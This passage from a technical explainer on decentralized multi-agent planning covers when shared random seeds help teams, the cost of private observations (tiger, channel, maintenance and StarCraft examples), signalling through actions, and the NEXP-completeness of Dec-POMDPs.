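- The seed is unrelated to the observations. A signal that lights up when transmitter 1 has a packet would help transmitter 2, but it would do so by carrying information.

- The designers can give agents different rules. The best member may require agent 1 to output 0 and agent 2 to output 1, which identical copies with identical inputs cannot do.

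- The agents remember everything they have observed and done. Without this, the same recorded history can recur within a run, and step 3 no longer works. The policy that results from fixing the seed may also require more memory than the agents have.

- The task ends. In an endless task with discounted rewards, some seed value is still at least as good as the average. However, the full history grows without limit and no real agent can store it, so the memory assumption fails.

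### When every agent sees the state

A related theorem covers a wider class of joint policies but relies on a much stronger assumption about information. In *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) propose multi-agent conditional policy factorization, a training method in which agents choose in order and each sees the earlier agents' choices. They call the resulting policy a dependent joint policy. Their theorem states that for every dependent joint policy there is an independent one (a product policy) with the same value in every state.

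For the proof, let $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected reward if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follows the dependent policy afterwards. The value of the dependent policy in $s$ is an average of $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ over joint actions, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of $Q$ in that state. Each agent sees $s$ and can look up its own part of a joint action, so the agents can produce either extreme while acting independently. If each agent gradually shifts its probabilities from its part of the worst joint action to its part of the best, the average of $Q$ changes continuously and at some point equals the dependent policy's value. Doing this in every state gives a product policy that can replace the dependent one at the first step, then at the second, and so on, without changing the value.

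In the paper's example, the dependent policy chooses the pairs AA and BB with probability 1/2 each. The two pairs are equally good, so an independent policy that always chooses AA earns the same reward, even though it never chooses BB. The team could also take the best joint action in every state, which is simpler than matching the dependent policy's value and never worse.

All of this depends on every agent seeing the state. Wang and colleagues say they assume this for the rigour of the proof, but in practice they give each agent only its own history. The channel example shows that the theorem can then fail. In one dependent policy, transmitter 1 sends whenever it has a packet, and transmitter 2 sends only if it has a packet and sees that transmitter 1 is not sending. This policy scores 1 unless both queues are empty, so it earns 3/4, while no product policy earns more than 1/2. The dependent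 policy does better because transmitter 2 can infer from transmitter 1's action whether the queue it cannot see is empty.

The loss may still be small in a particular task. The researchers compared dependent and independent policies on four maps from a set of StarCraft battles, with each agent acting on its own history, and found that both won at about the same rate throughout training. The theorem does not predict this result, which is specific to those maps and policies.

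When agents have private information, a shared seed can spread the expected reward more evenly across states, even though it doesn't increase the average. With the common coin, the transmitters earn 1 if both have packets and 1/2 if only one does. If only transmitter 1 ever sends, the average is the same, but they earn 1 whenever transmitter 1 has a packet and 0 when only transmitter 2 does. No product policy can match the coin in all three states, because earning 1 when both have packets requires one transmitter always to send and the other never to, and that pair earns 0 when only the silent transmitter has a packet.

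### Agents with limited memory

A finite-state controller is an agent with a fixed number of memory states, called nodes. The current node determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, and the agent moves to another node after each observation. An agent with only one node has no memory.

Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) use a small example in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* to show how a shared signal can help such agents. The task has two states, and each of two agents chooses A or B. In the first state, the pair AA earns *R* and moves the task to the second state. In the second state, BB earns *R* and moves the task back to the first. Any other pair earns −*R* and leaves the state unchanged. The agents receive the same observation in both states, so they cannot tell them apart. The task never ends, and rewards are discounted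 by β per step.

If each one-node agent tosses its own fair coin, the team picks the right pair a quarter of the time and averages −*R*/2 per step. No other independent one-node policy does better from both starting states. If both agents see the same coin, they can choose AA on heads and BB on tails, which is right half the time and averages 0. Two nodes per agent do much better without any coin. Starting from the first state, each agent plays A, then B, then A again, and the team is right every time:

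| Controllers | Expected total reward | With *R* = 1 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One node each, private coins | $-R/(2(1-\beta))$ | −5 |
| One node each, shared coin | 0 | 0 |
| Two nodes each, no coin | $R/(1-\beta)$ | 10 |

The gap between private and shared coins grows without limit as *R* increases. The no-gain argument fails at step 2. Fixing the coin's results in advance, say as heads, tails, tails, heads, gives the agents a definite plan, but one-node agents can't keep track of their place in it. The coin gives them a new instruction at every step, which makes up for some of the missing memory.

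Private randomness can help a memoryless agent for a similar reason. In this task, an agent that always chooses A gets stuck in the second state, but choosing randomly lets it leave. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that for any policy of a single memoryless agent, there is another at least as good that is deterministic at every observation only one state can produce. Randomness can therefore help only at observations that several states can produce, and in the example both states produce the agents' only observation.

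More memory can always replace the shared coin. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, for a given starting state, any finite controllers with a correlation device have a finite replacement without one that earns at least as much. Their device sends every agent the same signal, so it works as a shared seed. The proof considers the infinite sequences of signals that the device could produce. Because of discounting, signals far in the future hardly affect the value. There are two cases:

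- Some sequence is better than the average. Its first *k* signals, for a large enough *k*, followed by any repeating pattern, are still at least as good as the average.
- No sequence is better than the average. Then a repeating sequence that the device could produce cannot be worse either. If it were, all the sequences with the same opening would be worse too, and since that opening has a positive probability, they would pull the average below the maximum.

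Either way, some sequence that eventually repeats is good enough. Each agent can store it as a loop of extra nodes and step through it in time with the others.

How much extra memory is required is an open problem, but the proof suggests a rough upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing every signal after the first *k* alters the value by at most $\beta^k/(1-\beta)$. With β = 0.9 and a best sequence that beats the average by 0.1, 44 signals are enough. The limit grows as this advantage shrinks, but the true requirement can be far lower, as in the AA and BB example, which needs only two signals.

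In experiments, a correlation device can also appear useful because the search for a policy has gone badly. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* compares methods on the channel task with uneven odds, where always giving the first agent the channel earns 9.1. An older method, which improves one node at a time, produced these averages over ten runs:

| Nodes per agent | Without a device | With a two-state device |
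|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.687 | 6.290 |
| 2 | 4.068 | 7.749 |
| 3 | 8.637 | 7.781 |
| 4 | 7.857 | 8.165 |

The device helped at three of the four sizes. However, the paper's own optimization method reached 9.1 at every size without it, so the task did not require shared randomness. Adding the device to that method only increased the computing time, from about 4,100 to 10,100 seconds at four nodes.

### Teams that must keep an average within a limit

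Constraints can make a shared random seed useful even to agents with perfect memory and no private information. Suppose two agents each choose one of two servers. They score 1 if they choose the same one, and the expected number of agents on each server may not exceed 1. Because the limit applies to the average, both agents may use a given server together at most half the time.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agents' probabilities of choosing server 1. The limit for server 1 is $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, and the limit for server 2 is $2 - p_1 - p_2 \le 1$. Together they require $p_2 = 1 - p_1$. If the agents choose independently, the probability that they match is

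$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 2p_1(1-p_1) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a shared fair coin, both agents choose server 1 on heads and server 2 on tails. They always match, so they score 1, and the expected number of agents on each server is exactly 1. Deterministic agents do worst, scoring 0, because the limits force them onto different servers.

Averaging still works here, but the team can no longer use it to replace the coin with a fixed policy. The coin's policy is an average of "both on server 1" and "both on server 2", and each of these scores 1. But each also puts two agents on the same server every time, which breaks the limit.

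*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) studies this problem for teams that act over many steps. Such a team minimizes one long-run cost and keeps others within limits, as the operators of an energy grid or a communication network might. The paper describes each policy by its occupation measure, which lists the discounted probability of every combination of joint history and joint action. Each long-run cost is a weighted sum of the entries in this list. If the agents randomize independently, the set of achievable lists is generally not convex. In the server example, the set contains the list for both agents on server 1 and the list for both on server 2, but not the midpoint between them.

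This matters for a common way of solving constrained problems, which replaces each limit with a penalty for exceeding it. Let the penalties be λ for server 1 and μ for server 2, per expected agent above 1, with an equal credit per expected agent below 1. Putting both agents on server 1 then scores 1 − λ + μ, and putting both on server 2 scores 1 + λ − μ. At least one of these scores is 1 or more for any λ and μ. The best independent policy that respects the limits scores only 1/2, so no penalties make it the best choice. A method that only adjusts the penalties can swing between the two servers and never settle on that policy. With a shared coin, the best score within the limits rises to 1, which removes the gap between 1/2 and 1.

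Khan and Subramanian also show that agents randomizing privately can achieve the same results whether they toss coins at every step or each draw a complete deterministic policy at the start. If they randomize jointly, a shared seed that selects among deterministic joint policies achieves everything that a seed selecting among randomized ones does. When the number of possible observations is finite, this also matches a coordinator that sees only the common information and randomly issues each agent a rule for acting on its private history. The agents can therefore use one shared seed drawn before the run instead of new shared randomness at each step.

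The seed can also be small. In a task with finitely many deterministic joint policies and *K* limits, choosing the best mixture is a linear program, and some best solution uses at most *K* + 1 of them. But the seed must produce the right probabilities. If the limits were 2/3 of an agent on server 1 and 4/3 on server 2, the team would have to use server 1 exactly one third of the time to score 1. A single fair coin cannot produce that mixture, but a seed with three equally likely values can.

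In a repeated task, a shared clock can often replace the coin. If both agents use server 1 in odd minutes and server 2 in even minutes, they always match, and each server averages one agent over time. A clock that shows whether a step is odd or even would also let the one-node agents above alternate between AA and BB and earn the full $R/(1-\beta)$, which they cannot do with the coin.

Whether the substitution works depends on how the limit is defined. If later steps count for less, strict alternation gives slightly more weight to whichever server comes first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weighted average on that server is 2/1.9, or about 1.05 agents, which is over the limit. For any discount factor of at least 1/2, some fixed schedule balances the two servers exactly, but it may never repeat, and agents with finite memory might then only be able to approximate it. If the limit applies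 to the expected number at each moment, a clock does not help, because both agents are certain to be on the same server in any given minute.

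## What private observations cost

In the channel example, a controller that sees both queues succeeds unless both are empty, so it earns 3/4. The best pair of local policies earns 1/2. A shared coin cannot close this gap because, even with one, neither transmitter knows whether the other has a packet.

### Solving the two-transmitter example

No way of correlating the two transmitters' choices raises the reward above 1/2, as long as it reveals nothing about the queues. Let α be the probability that transmitter 1 sends when it has a packet, and β the same for transmitter 2. Under a non-signalling policy, neither number depends on the other queue. If only one transmitter has a packet, the team earns α or β on average. If both have packets, success requires one of them to wait, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha) + (1-\beta)$. Averaged over the four queue states, the reward is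 at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\alpha + \beta + (1-\alpha) + (1-\beta)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Entangled particles therefore add nothing here, although they do in the CHSH game.

A single bit from transmitter 1 to transmitter 2 restores the full 3/4. Transmitter 1 reports whether it has a packet and sends the packet if so, and transmitter 2 sends only when transmitter 1 has none. The bit helps because it depends on transmitter 1's queue. If noise flips the bit with probability ε, the team makes a mistake with that probability whenever transmitter 2 has a packet, and earns $3/4 - \varepsilon/2$. At ε = 1/2 the bit is unrelated to the queue, and the team earns only 1/2. A seed also gives no gain over 1/2, because it is by definition independent of everything the agents observe.

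The loss depends on how uncertain the agents are about each other. Suppose each transmitter has a packet with probability *p*. A central controller's expected reward is $2p - p^2$. If *p* is below 1/2, the best local policies let both transmitters send whenever they have a packet, and lose $p^2$ to collisions. If *p* is above 1/2, only one transmitter should ever send, and the team loses $p(1-p)$ because sometimes only the other one has a packet. The loss is 0.01 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.09 at *p* = 0.9, and it peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 1/2.

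### Full state, pooled observations and local observations

In the channel example the two observations together reveal the state, but in most problems the agents' combined observations don't, because sensors are noisy or miss things. It is then useful to compare the best expected reward on the same task for three cases: a controller that sees the true state, a controller that instantly receives every agent's observations, and agents that each act on their own history.

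$$V_{\text{state}} \ge V_{\text{pooled}} \ge V_{\text{local}}$$

The order holds because a decision-maker can always ignore extra information. A controller that sees the state can simulate the noisy observations and act on those, and a controller with pooled observations can imitate any set of local policies.

The first gap is the value that even a central controller loses because its sensors are imperfect. The second is the value lost when agents do not share their observations. Having each agent choose its own action does not add to the second gap. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that when every agent sees the state, a rule from states to joint actions splits trivially into one rule per agent. The same is true of a deterministic rule based on pooled histories, because each agent can look up its own part of the joint action.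 So $V_{\text{pooled}} - V_{\text{local}}$ measures only the loss from private information, provided that both values can be computed.

### The decentralized tiger problem

A small test problem that Nair and colleagues published in 2003 shows both gaps. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. After either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the agents start again with no information. Neither agent can see what the other does or hear what the other heard.

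| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

With three steps, the best local policy has both agents listen twice. If an agent heard the tiger on the same side both times, it then opens the door on the other side. Otherwise, it listens again. Both agents open the treasure door 52% of the time, one opens it while the other listens 37% of the time, and they open different doors 3% of the time. The last step adds 9.19 on average and the two listening steps subtract 4, for a total of 5.19.

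A controller with pooled observations gets two reports from every round of listening. They agree with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time, so sending both agents to the indicated door earns 17.89 on average. If they disagree, they cancel out and the controller knows as little as before. For a horizon *h* of at least 4, the best total is therefore

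$$V_h = -2 + 0.745\,(17.89 + V_{h-2}) + 0.255\,V_{h-1}$$

with $V_2 = 10.82$ and $V_3 = 13.02$. (With only three steps, it is slightly better to use the spare one to listen again before opening.) A controller that sees the state simply earns 20 at every step.

The table lists these values beside results for local policies. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* reports the exact optimum for horizons 3 and 4. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) reports the optimum for horizons 6 and 10 and the upper limits for longer horizons. The policy listed for horizon 20 comes from *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026).

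| Horizon | Full state | Pooled observations | Best local policy found | Upper limit for local policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 13.0 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 22.7 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 6 | 120 | 35.1 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| 10 | 200 | 60.5 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| 20 | 400 | 125.2 | 31.58 | 38.28 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 319.9 | 81.03 | 101.32 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 644.4 | 170.91 | 206.44 |

At horizon 100, noisy hearing lowers the agents' reward by about 1,356, and not sharing what they hear lowers it by at least another 438. The second loss is more than two thirds of the reward they could get by sharing.

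The penalties explain why the loss is so large. An agent that is fairly sure where the tiger is cannot tell whether its partner is also sure or has heard the opposite, so it has to wait until its evidence is strong enough that its partner has probably reached the same conclusion. With four steps, each agent opens a door only after hearing the tiger on the same side three times in a row. That raises the average reward of the last step from 9.19 to 10.80, but the extra round of listening takes 2 off the total reward, so the team earns less with four steps than with three.

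### How planners use the easier problems

The upper two values are much easier to compute than the local optimum, so planning programs use them to limit their search. Multi-agent A*, a common method of this kind, builds a joint policy one step at a time. For each partial policy, it adds the exact expected reward of the steps already fixed to an upper bound on the reward from the remaining steps. If the sum is lower than the value of a complete policy already found, the program discards every policy that begins that way. The bound is never too low, so the search cannot discard the best policy.

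A tighter bound lets the program discard more. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* compares the two bounds above with one that falls between the pooled and local values, in which agents learn each other's observations one step late. On the tiger problem with four steps, all three lead to the same optimum at very different speeds:

| What the bound assumes | Partial policies examined | Search time |
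|---|---|---|
| The state is visible | 37.5 billion | 5 days |
| Observations are pooled at once | 560 million | 99 minutes |
| Observations are pooled one step late | 301 million | 53 minutes |

On a five-step version of the channel problem, the search took about five seconds with pooled observations and had not finished after five days with the full-state bound.

A loose bound can also lead to a worse policy when a planner saves time by keeping only the most promising continuation at each step. On the four-step tiger problem, such a planner using full-state values found a policy worth 3.19 instead of 4.80. Each agent opened a door after only two matching observations. Full-state values are calculated as if the tiger's position will be visible from the next step on, so further listening seems wasteful. Single-agent planners have a similar problem. According to *Tighter Value-Function Approximations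 for POMDPs* (2025), two leading ones start from a bound calculated as if the state were revealed one step late, and this bound is often loose in practice.

For long horizons, even the pooled value takes too much computation on many problems, because the number of possible beliefs about the state grows exponentially with the number of steps. Koops and colleagues instead let the agents act on local information for a few steps, then reveal the pooled observations and, one step later, the true state, and repeat. Revealing the information in this order keeps the upper bound somewhat tighter. The method gave the first upper bounds at horizons up to 100 on several standard problems.

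The best value that agents can reach from local observations lies between the value of a good local policy and an upper limit, so these two figures also bound how far it falls below the full-state value. In box pushing, two robots can push small boxes alone or a large one together. In the grid problem, two robots try to meet on a grid of four squares. In the Mars problem, rovers visit sites to collect data, and the best policy at this horizon comes from Sinha and colleagues.

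| Problem and horizon | Full state | Upper limit for local policies | Best local policy found | Loss relative to full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, 100 | 2,628.1 | 2,453.4 | 2,433.5 | 6.6–7.4% |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 289.0 | 265.7 | 253.9 | 8.1–12.1% |
| Grid meeting, 20 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 8.9–21.9% |
| Tiger, 100 | 2,000 | 206.4 | 170.9 | 89.7–91.5% |

The tiger problem is an extreme case. In the other three problems, some of the loss comes from imperfect sensors, so private information may account for only a small part of it. The value with pooled observations would show how large that part is, but the bounds don't include it.

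### Signalling through actions

Agents that cannot send messages can still pass information if one agent's action changes what another sees later. The non-signalling condition does not prevent this because it applies only within a single step. For example, suppose agent 1 sees a random bit, and the team gets a reward of 1 if agent 2 names that bit at the next step. Before answering, agent 2 sees whether agent 1 moved left or right, and moving right reduces the team's reward by 0.1. If agent 1 considered only this penalty, it would always move left, and agent 2 would be right half the time. If agent 1 instead moves right exactly when the bit is 1, agent 2 is always right and the average penalty is 0.05, so the team's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

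Agent 1 takes a worse action at the first step so that agent 2 can infer what agent 1 saw. Sinha and colleagues count this kind of signaling among the basic difficulties of Dec-POMDPs, because a planner has to judge each action by its direct effect and by what the other agents will infer from it. Signaling is pointless when the agents pool their observations, so there is no reason for a policy derived from the pooled problem to include it.

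The classic demonstration is Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968). It has two controllers, which act one after the other to minimize a common cost:

1. A random number $x_0$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees it exactly and moves it to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$, at a cost of $k^2u_1^2$.
2. Controller 2 sees only $y = x_1 + v$, where the noise *v* is normal with standard deviation 1. It chooses $u_2$, and the team pays $(x_1 - u_2)^2$.

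If controller 2 also knew $x_0$, the team's cost would be zero, because controller 1 would leave $x_0$ unchanged and controller 2 would choose $u_2 = x_0$. The whole cost therefore comes from private information.

Everything about the set-up suggests linear rules, in which each controller multiplies what it sees by a constant. The variables combine linearly, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal, and under these conditions a linear rule is optimal for a single controller that remembers all its observations. Take *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5, a common choice in later work. If controller 1 sets $x_1 = \lambda x_0$ and controller 2 uses the best multiple of *y*, the expected cost is

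$$(1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{25\lambda^2}{1 + 25\lambda^2}$$

No value of λ brings this below 0.96. Controller 1 can instead move every positive $x_0$ to 4 and every negative one to −4. The average squared move is about 9.08, and multiplying by $k^2 = 0.04$ gives a cost of 0.363. Controller 2 chooses 4 if *y* is positive and −4 otherwise. The noise makes it choose wrongly only about 3 times in 100,000, which adds 0.002. The total is 0.365, little more than a third of the best linear cost.

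A linear rule fails because it leaves $x_1$ spread over a continuous range. Noise then always hides its exact position, and controller 1 can reduce the uncertainty only by shrinking the whole range towards zero, which requires large, heavily penalized moves. Under the two-point rule, controller 1 instead accepts a penalty for moving the value to one of two points, which are far enough apart for controller 2 to distinguish them despite the noise.

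Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists and that for some values of *k* and σ it is not linear. The advantage does not depend on the numbers above. If σ grows while *k*σ stays at 1, the best linear cost approaches 1, while the cost of the best two-point rule approaches $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 0.363. Rules with more than two points can do better still. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001), in *The Witsenhausen Counterexample*, searched over staircase-shaped rules and reached a cost of about 0.167 for *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5. Signalling therefore recovers most, but not all, of what the linear team loses to private information, and it requires rules that a search for a slightly better linear rule would not find.

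### A measured loss in engineering maintenance

The problems so far are either small enough to analyse by hand or chosen to be difficult. Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss in a more practical setting, the maintenance systems described in the first section. Each of the four components is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and deteriorates at random. At each step, the component's agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections are usually correct, and without one the agent learns nothing new about its component. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, depending on the component, and a system failure costs 750.

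The experiment varied how many components the system needs in order to work. For each setting, the researchers ran nine learning methods ten times and compared the policies with a near-optimal plan for a single controller that receives all the observations. The reference is therefore the pooled value, which is the right one for isolating private information. The table shows how far the cost of the best policy in each group exceeded that of the plan:

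| Components the system needs | One learned central controller | Pooled observations, separate choice of actions | Local observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% | −0.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 6.3% |

(The negative figure is within the simulation error.) When the system needs every component, an agent gains little from information about the others because it must keep its own component working regardless. When some components are redundant, the right decision depends on the state of the others, which an agent with only local observations cannot see.

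Much of the 6.3% may come from training rather than from local observations, since training lost a similar amount with full information. In the middle column's method, every agent sees all the observations and only the choice of actions is separate. The best policy of this kind must do as well as the central plan, because each agent can look up its own part of that plan. The method's 6.8% excess therefore comes entirely from training that settled on a worse policy, which maintained only component 2 where the plan maintained components 1 and 2. The reported average of 10.3% for decentralized methods includes this method, although its agents do not act on local observations. The six methods whose agents do act on local observations average 10.9%.

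Under the best local policy, the agents manage with very little information. Agents 3 and 4, whose components cost the most to repair, do nothing. Agents 1 and 2 each repair their component every five steps, three steps apart, without inspecting anything. They have no clock, but without inspections, each agent's estimated probability of damage rises the same way after every repair, so the agent can infer from it how much time has passed. The staggered schedule makes it unlikely that both components are in bad condition at once, and neither agent needs to know the condition of the other's component.

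In this system, the best policy that uses only local observations is at most 6.3% worse than the reference plan, because training found one that good. The gap to the true optimum could be larger, because the plan itself may not be optimal. For the system that needs only one component, the planner's bounds place the lowest possible cost only between 43.67 and the plan's 50.41.

### Whether popular benchmarks need private information

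A learning method can do well on a benchmark without coping with private information if the benchmark hardly requires it to. Sinha and colleagues found signs of this in the standard planning problems. They computed policies for memoryless agents, which choose actions from the current step number and their latest observation. At horizon 100, these agents earned 2,229 in box pushing, about 91% of the upper limit for any local policy. On the Mars problem they earned 252.6, while agents with three memory states earned 253.9. In the tiger problem, however, memoryless agents earned −123, while agents with four memory states earned 152.

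The tiger problem has two states, while box pushing and Mars rovers are among the largest problems in the collection. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a problem's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty and ask for benchmarks in which agents need memory. Amato notes that policies based on a single observation do well mainly when a problem is not really partially observable or when past observations don't help.

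The best-known case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles released in 2019 that became the usual test for cooperative learning. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a certain distance. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose only observation was how many steps had passed, and these agents still won a substantial share of their battles on many of the maps. Each original map starts every battle with the same units in the same places and adds little randomness afterwards, so a team can memorize a sequence of moves that works. This may also be why Wang and colleagues saw no difference on four StarCraft maps between agents that chose independently and agents that saw their teammates' choices.

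The new version randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions, and gives each type its true sight and attack range from the game. Agents that ignored their observations then did poorly. This shows that agents need their own observations, but not that they do worse without their teammates' observations, since an agent might learn all it needs from its own surroundings.

Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which an enemy within range may be invisible to some agents. Only the first agent to spot it is sure to see it. Teammates standing side by side can then have different information about the same enemy, much like two agents who hear the tiger behind different doors. A low win rate on this variant does not measure how much the agents lose because their information is private, since they may have learned badly. Measuring that loss would require the comparison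 used in the maintenance study, with a strong reference policy that fights the same battles but receives every agent's observations.

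## Why the best decentralized policy is hard to find

Suppose two agents act for five steps. Each has two actions and two possible observations, and each makes its first choice before observing anything. Over the five steps, an agent has 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 possible histories. A deterministic local policy needs an action for each of these 31 histories, so each agent has $2^{31}$ policies, about two billion, and the two agents together have $2^{62}$ pairs of policies. A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would take 146 years to try them all.

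Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the general formula. If *n* agents have *a* actions and *o* observations each and act for *T* steps, the number of deterministic joint policies is

$$a^{\,n(o^T-1)/(o-1)}$$

The count grows fastest with the number of steps, because that number appears in an exponent of an exponent. A third agent would raise the count to $2^{93}$, but a sixth step would raise it to $2^{126}$.

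A large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard. A central controller that receives both agents' observations has even more policies to choose from, $2^{682}$, because it can react to every combination of observations. But it can plan backwards, taking each possible record of past joint actions and observations, working out how likely each state is, and picking the best joint action whatever it would do after any other record. Five steps produce 69,905 such records, and a computer can quickly compare the four joint actions for each.

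This shortcut doesn't work when the agents act separately. At the last step, agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do, and agent 2 may have any of 16 histories. Agent 2's action after each history depends in turn on agent 1's whole rule for choosing actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state, a single probability distribution over states that all the agents share and could use to plan the remaining steps.

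### Comparing one controller with a team

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the required time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description. It deals in yes-or-no questions, so the question here is whether a given task has a joint policy worth at least some number *K*. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that. Four classes matter:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the description's length.
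- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.

Each class includes the ones before it. Nobody has proved that they are all different, but P and NEXP are known to differ. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

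| Who decides | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The state | P-complete |
| One controller | Partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Each its own observations | NEXP-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the two results for a single controller in 1987. All three assume that the task has fewer steps than states.

A planner for a single controller with partial observations can explore the possible futures one branch at a time and discard each branch after computing its value, so it needs little memory. A planner for a team must store an exponentially large table of actions, because the same local history occurs in many branches and the agent must act the same way in all of them. In the worst case, known exact methods for a single controller take exponential time, and planning for a team probably takes doubly exponential time.

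### A policy as a tiling

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved the result for teams in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Half of the proof, showing that the problem belongs to NEXP, is short. If a good enough joint policy exists, one can write it down as a table and then calculate its value, each in exponential time.

For the other half, they translated a known NEXP-complete problem into a task for two agents. The problem's inputs are a set of tile types, lists of which pairs may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other, and a number *n*. The goal is to decide whether tiles can fill an *n*-by-*n* grid so that all neighbours are compatible and the top left corner has tile type 0. The difficulty comes from writing *n* in binary. Thirty binary digits are enough to describe a grid with about a billion cells on each side, and a proof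 that a tiling exists may have to list every cell.

The agents' task runs as follows:

1. The environment draws two cells at random, one bit of their coordinates at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first cell, and agent 2 only those of the second.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its cell.
3. The team gets 0 if the answers obey four rules, and −1 otherwise. If the cells are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the first cell is the top left corner, its tile must be type 0. If the first cell is directly to the left of the second, the pair must be on the side-by-side list, and if it is directly above, the pair must be on the other list.

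If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance, answer from it, and always get 0. Conversely, if a pair of policies has an expected reward of 0, no draw can produce −1. The rule about identical cells then forces both agents to use the same map from cells to tiles, and the other rules make that map a valid tiling. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when a tiling exists, so an algorithm that could solve every two-agent task could also solve every tiling problem.

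The translation works only if the task's description stays short. Recording both cells in the state would require $n^4$ states, so the state records only how the cells relate. A small automaton can compute this relation as the bits arrive. For example, to test whether the second column number is one higher than the first, it reads the bits in pairs, starting with the least significant. Adding 1 turns any ones at the end into zeros and the next zero into a one, and leaves the rest unchanged, so the automaton only has to check for that pattern. With *n* = 1,024, the environment needs 40 steps to draw the two cells, while each agent's policy has to cover 1,048,576 cells.

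### What happens if the agents pool their questions

The proof depends on each agent not knowing the other's cell. Suppose there are two tile types, 0 and 1, and the only permitted side-by-side pair is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Vertical neighbours must match. No grid with three or more columns has a valid tiling, because a tile in the second column would have to be 1 as the right half of one pair and 0 as the left half of the next.

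A controller that sees both cells can still score 0 every time. When the cells are side by side, it gives the left one tile 0 and the right one tile 1. Otherwise, it gives both tile 0. The same cell can get different tiles in different draws, but no rule compares answers across draws. Separate agents can't do this, because an agent that sees only its own cell must give the same answer whichever cell the other agent has.

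If agent 2 were told both cells, that would be enough that we could no longer tell from the reward whether a tiling exists. Agent 1 could always answer 0, and agent 2 could answer 1 when its cell is directly to the right of agent 1's and 0 otherwise.

### When the pooled observations reveal the state

In the tiling task, the state records how the two cells relate, but neither agent sees this. Planning might be easier if the agents' observations together always revealed the state, as the two queues do in the channel example. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. The 2000 paper showed that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are NEXP-complete, but left the two-agent case open. Its proof adds an agent that sees the whole state but can do nothing.

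Bernstein, Givan and colleagues settled that case in the 2002 journal version, which has the same title. The obstacle was that at least one agent would now see how the cells relate and could choose its tile accordingly. Their new task therefore works out the relation only after the agents have answered:

1. The environment selects one bit position in each agent's cell address and fixes the bit there. It shows this position and bit to the other agent.
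2. It draws the remaining bits and shows each agent its own address.
3. Each agent names a tile type.
4. The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit, and an automaton works out how the cells relate. A wrong bit at a selected position costs 1.
5. The team loses 1 if the tiles break a rule.

An agent doesn't know which of its own bits the environment has stored, so any false bit risks a penalty, and even a tiny risk pushes the expected reward below 0. The hint about the other agent's cell doesn't help either. Neighbouring cells share at least one address bit, so any two neighbours can be drawn with each agent's hint matching its own address. Each agent must then allow for both having the same cell, so they must answer from one common tiling.

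Two-agent Dec-MDPs are therefore NEXP-complete too. If the agents pooled their observations, they would see the state and face a problem in P. The difference in complexity between the easiest and hardest rows of the table above is due entirely to private information.

### Approximate solutions and endless tasks

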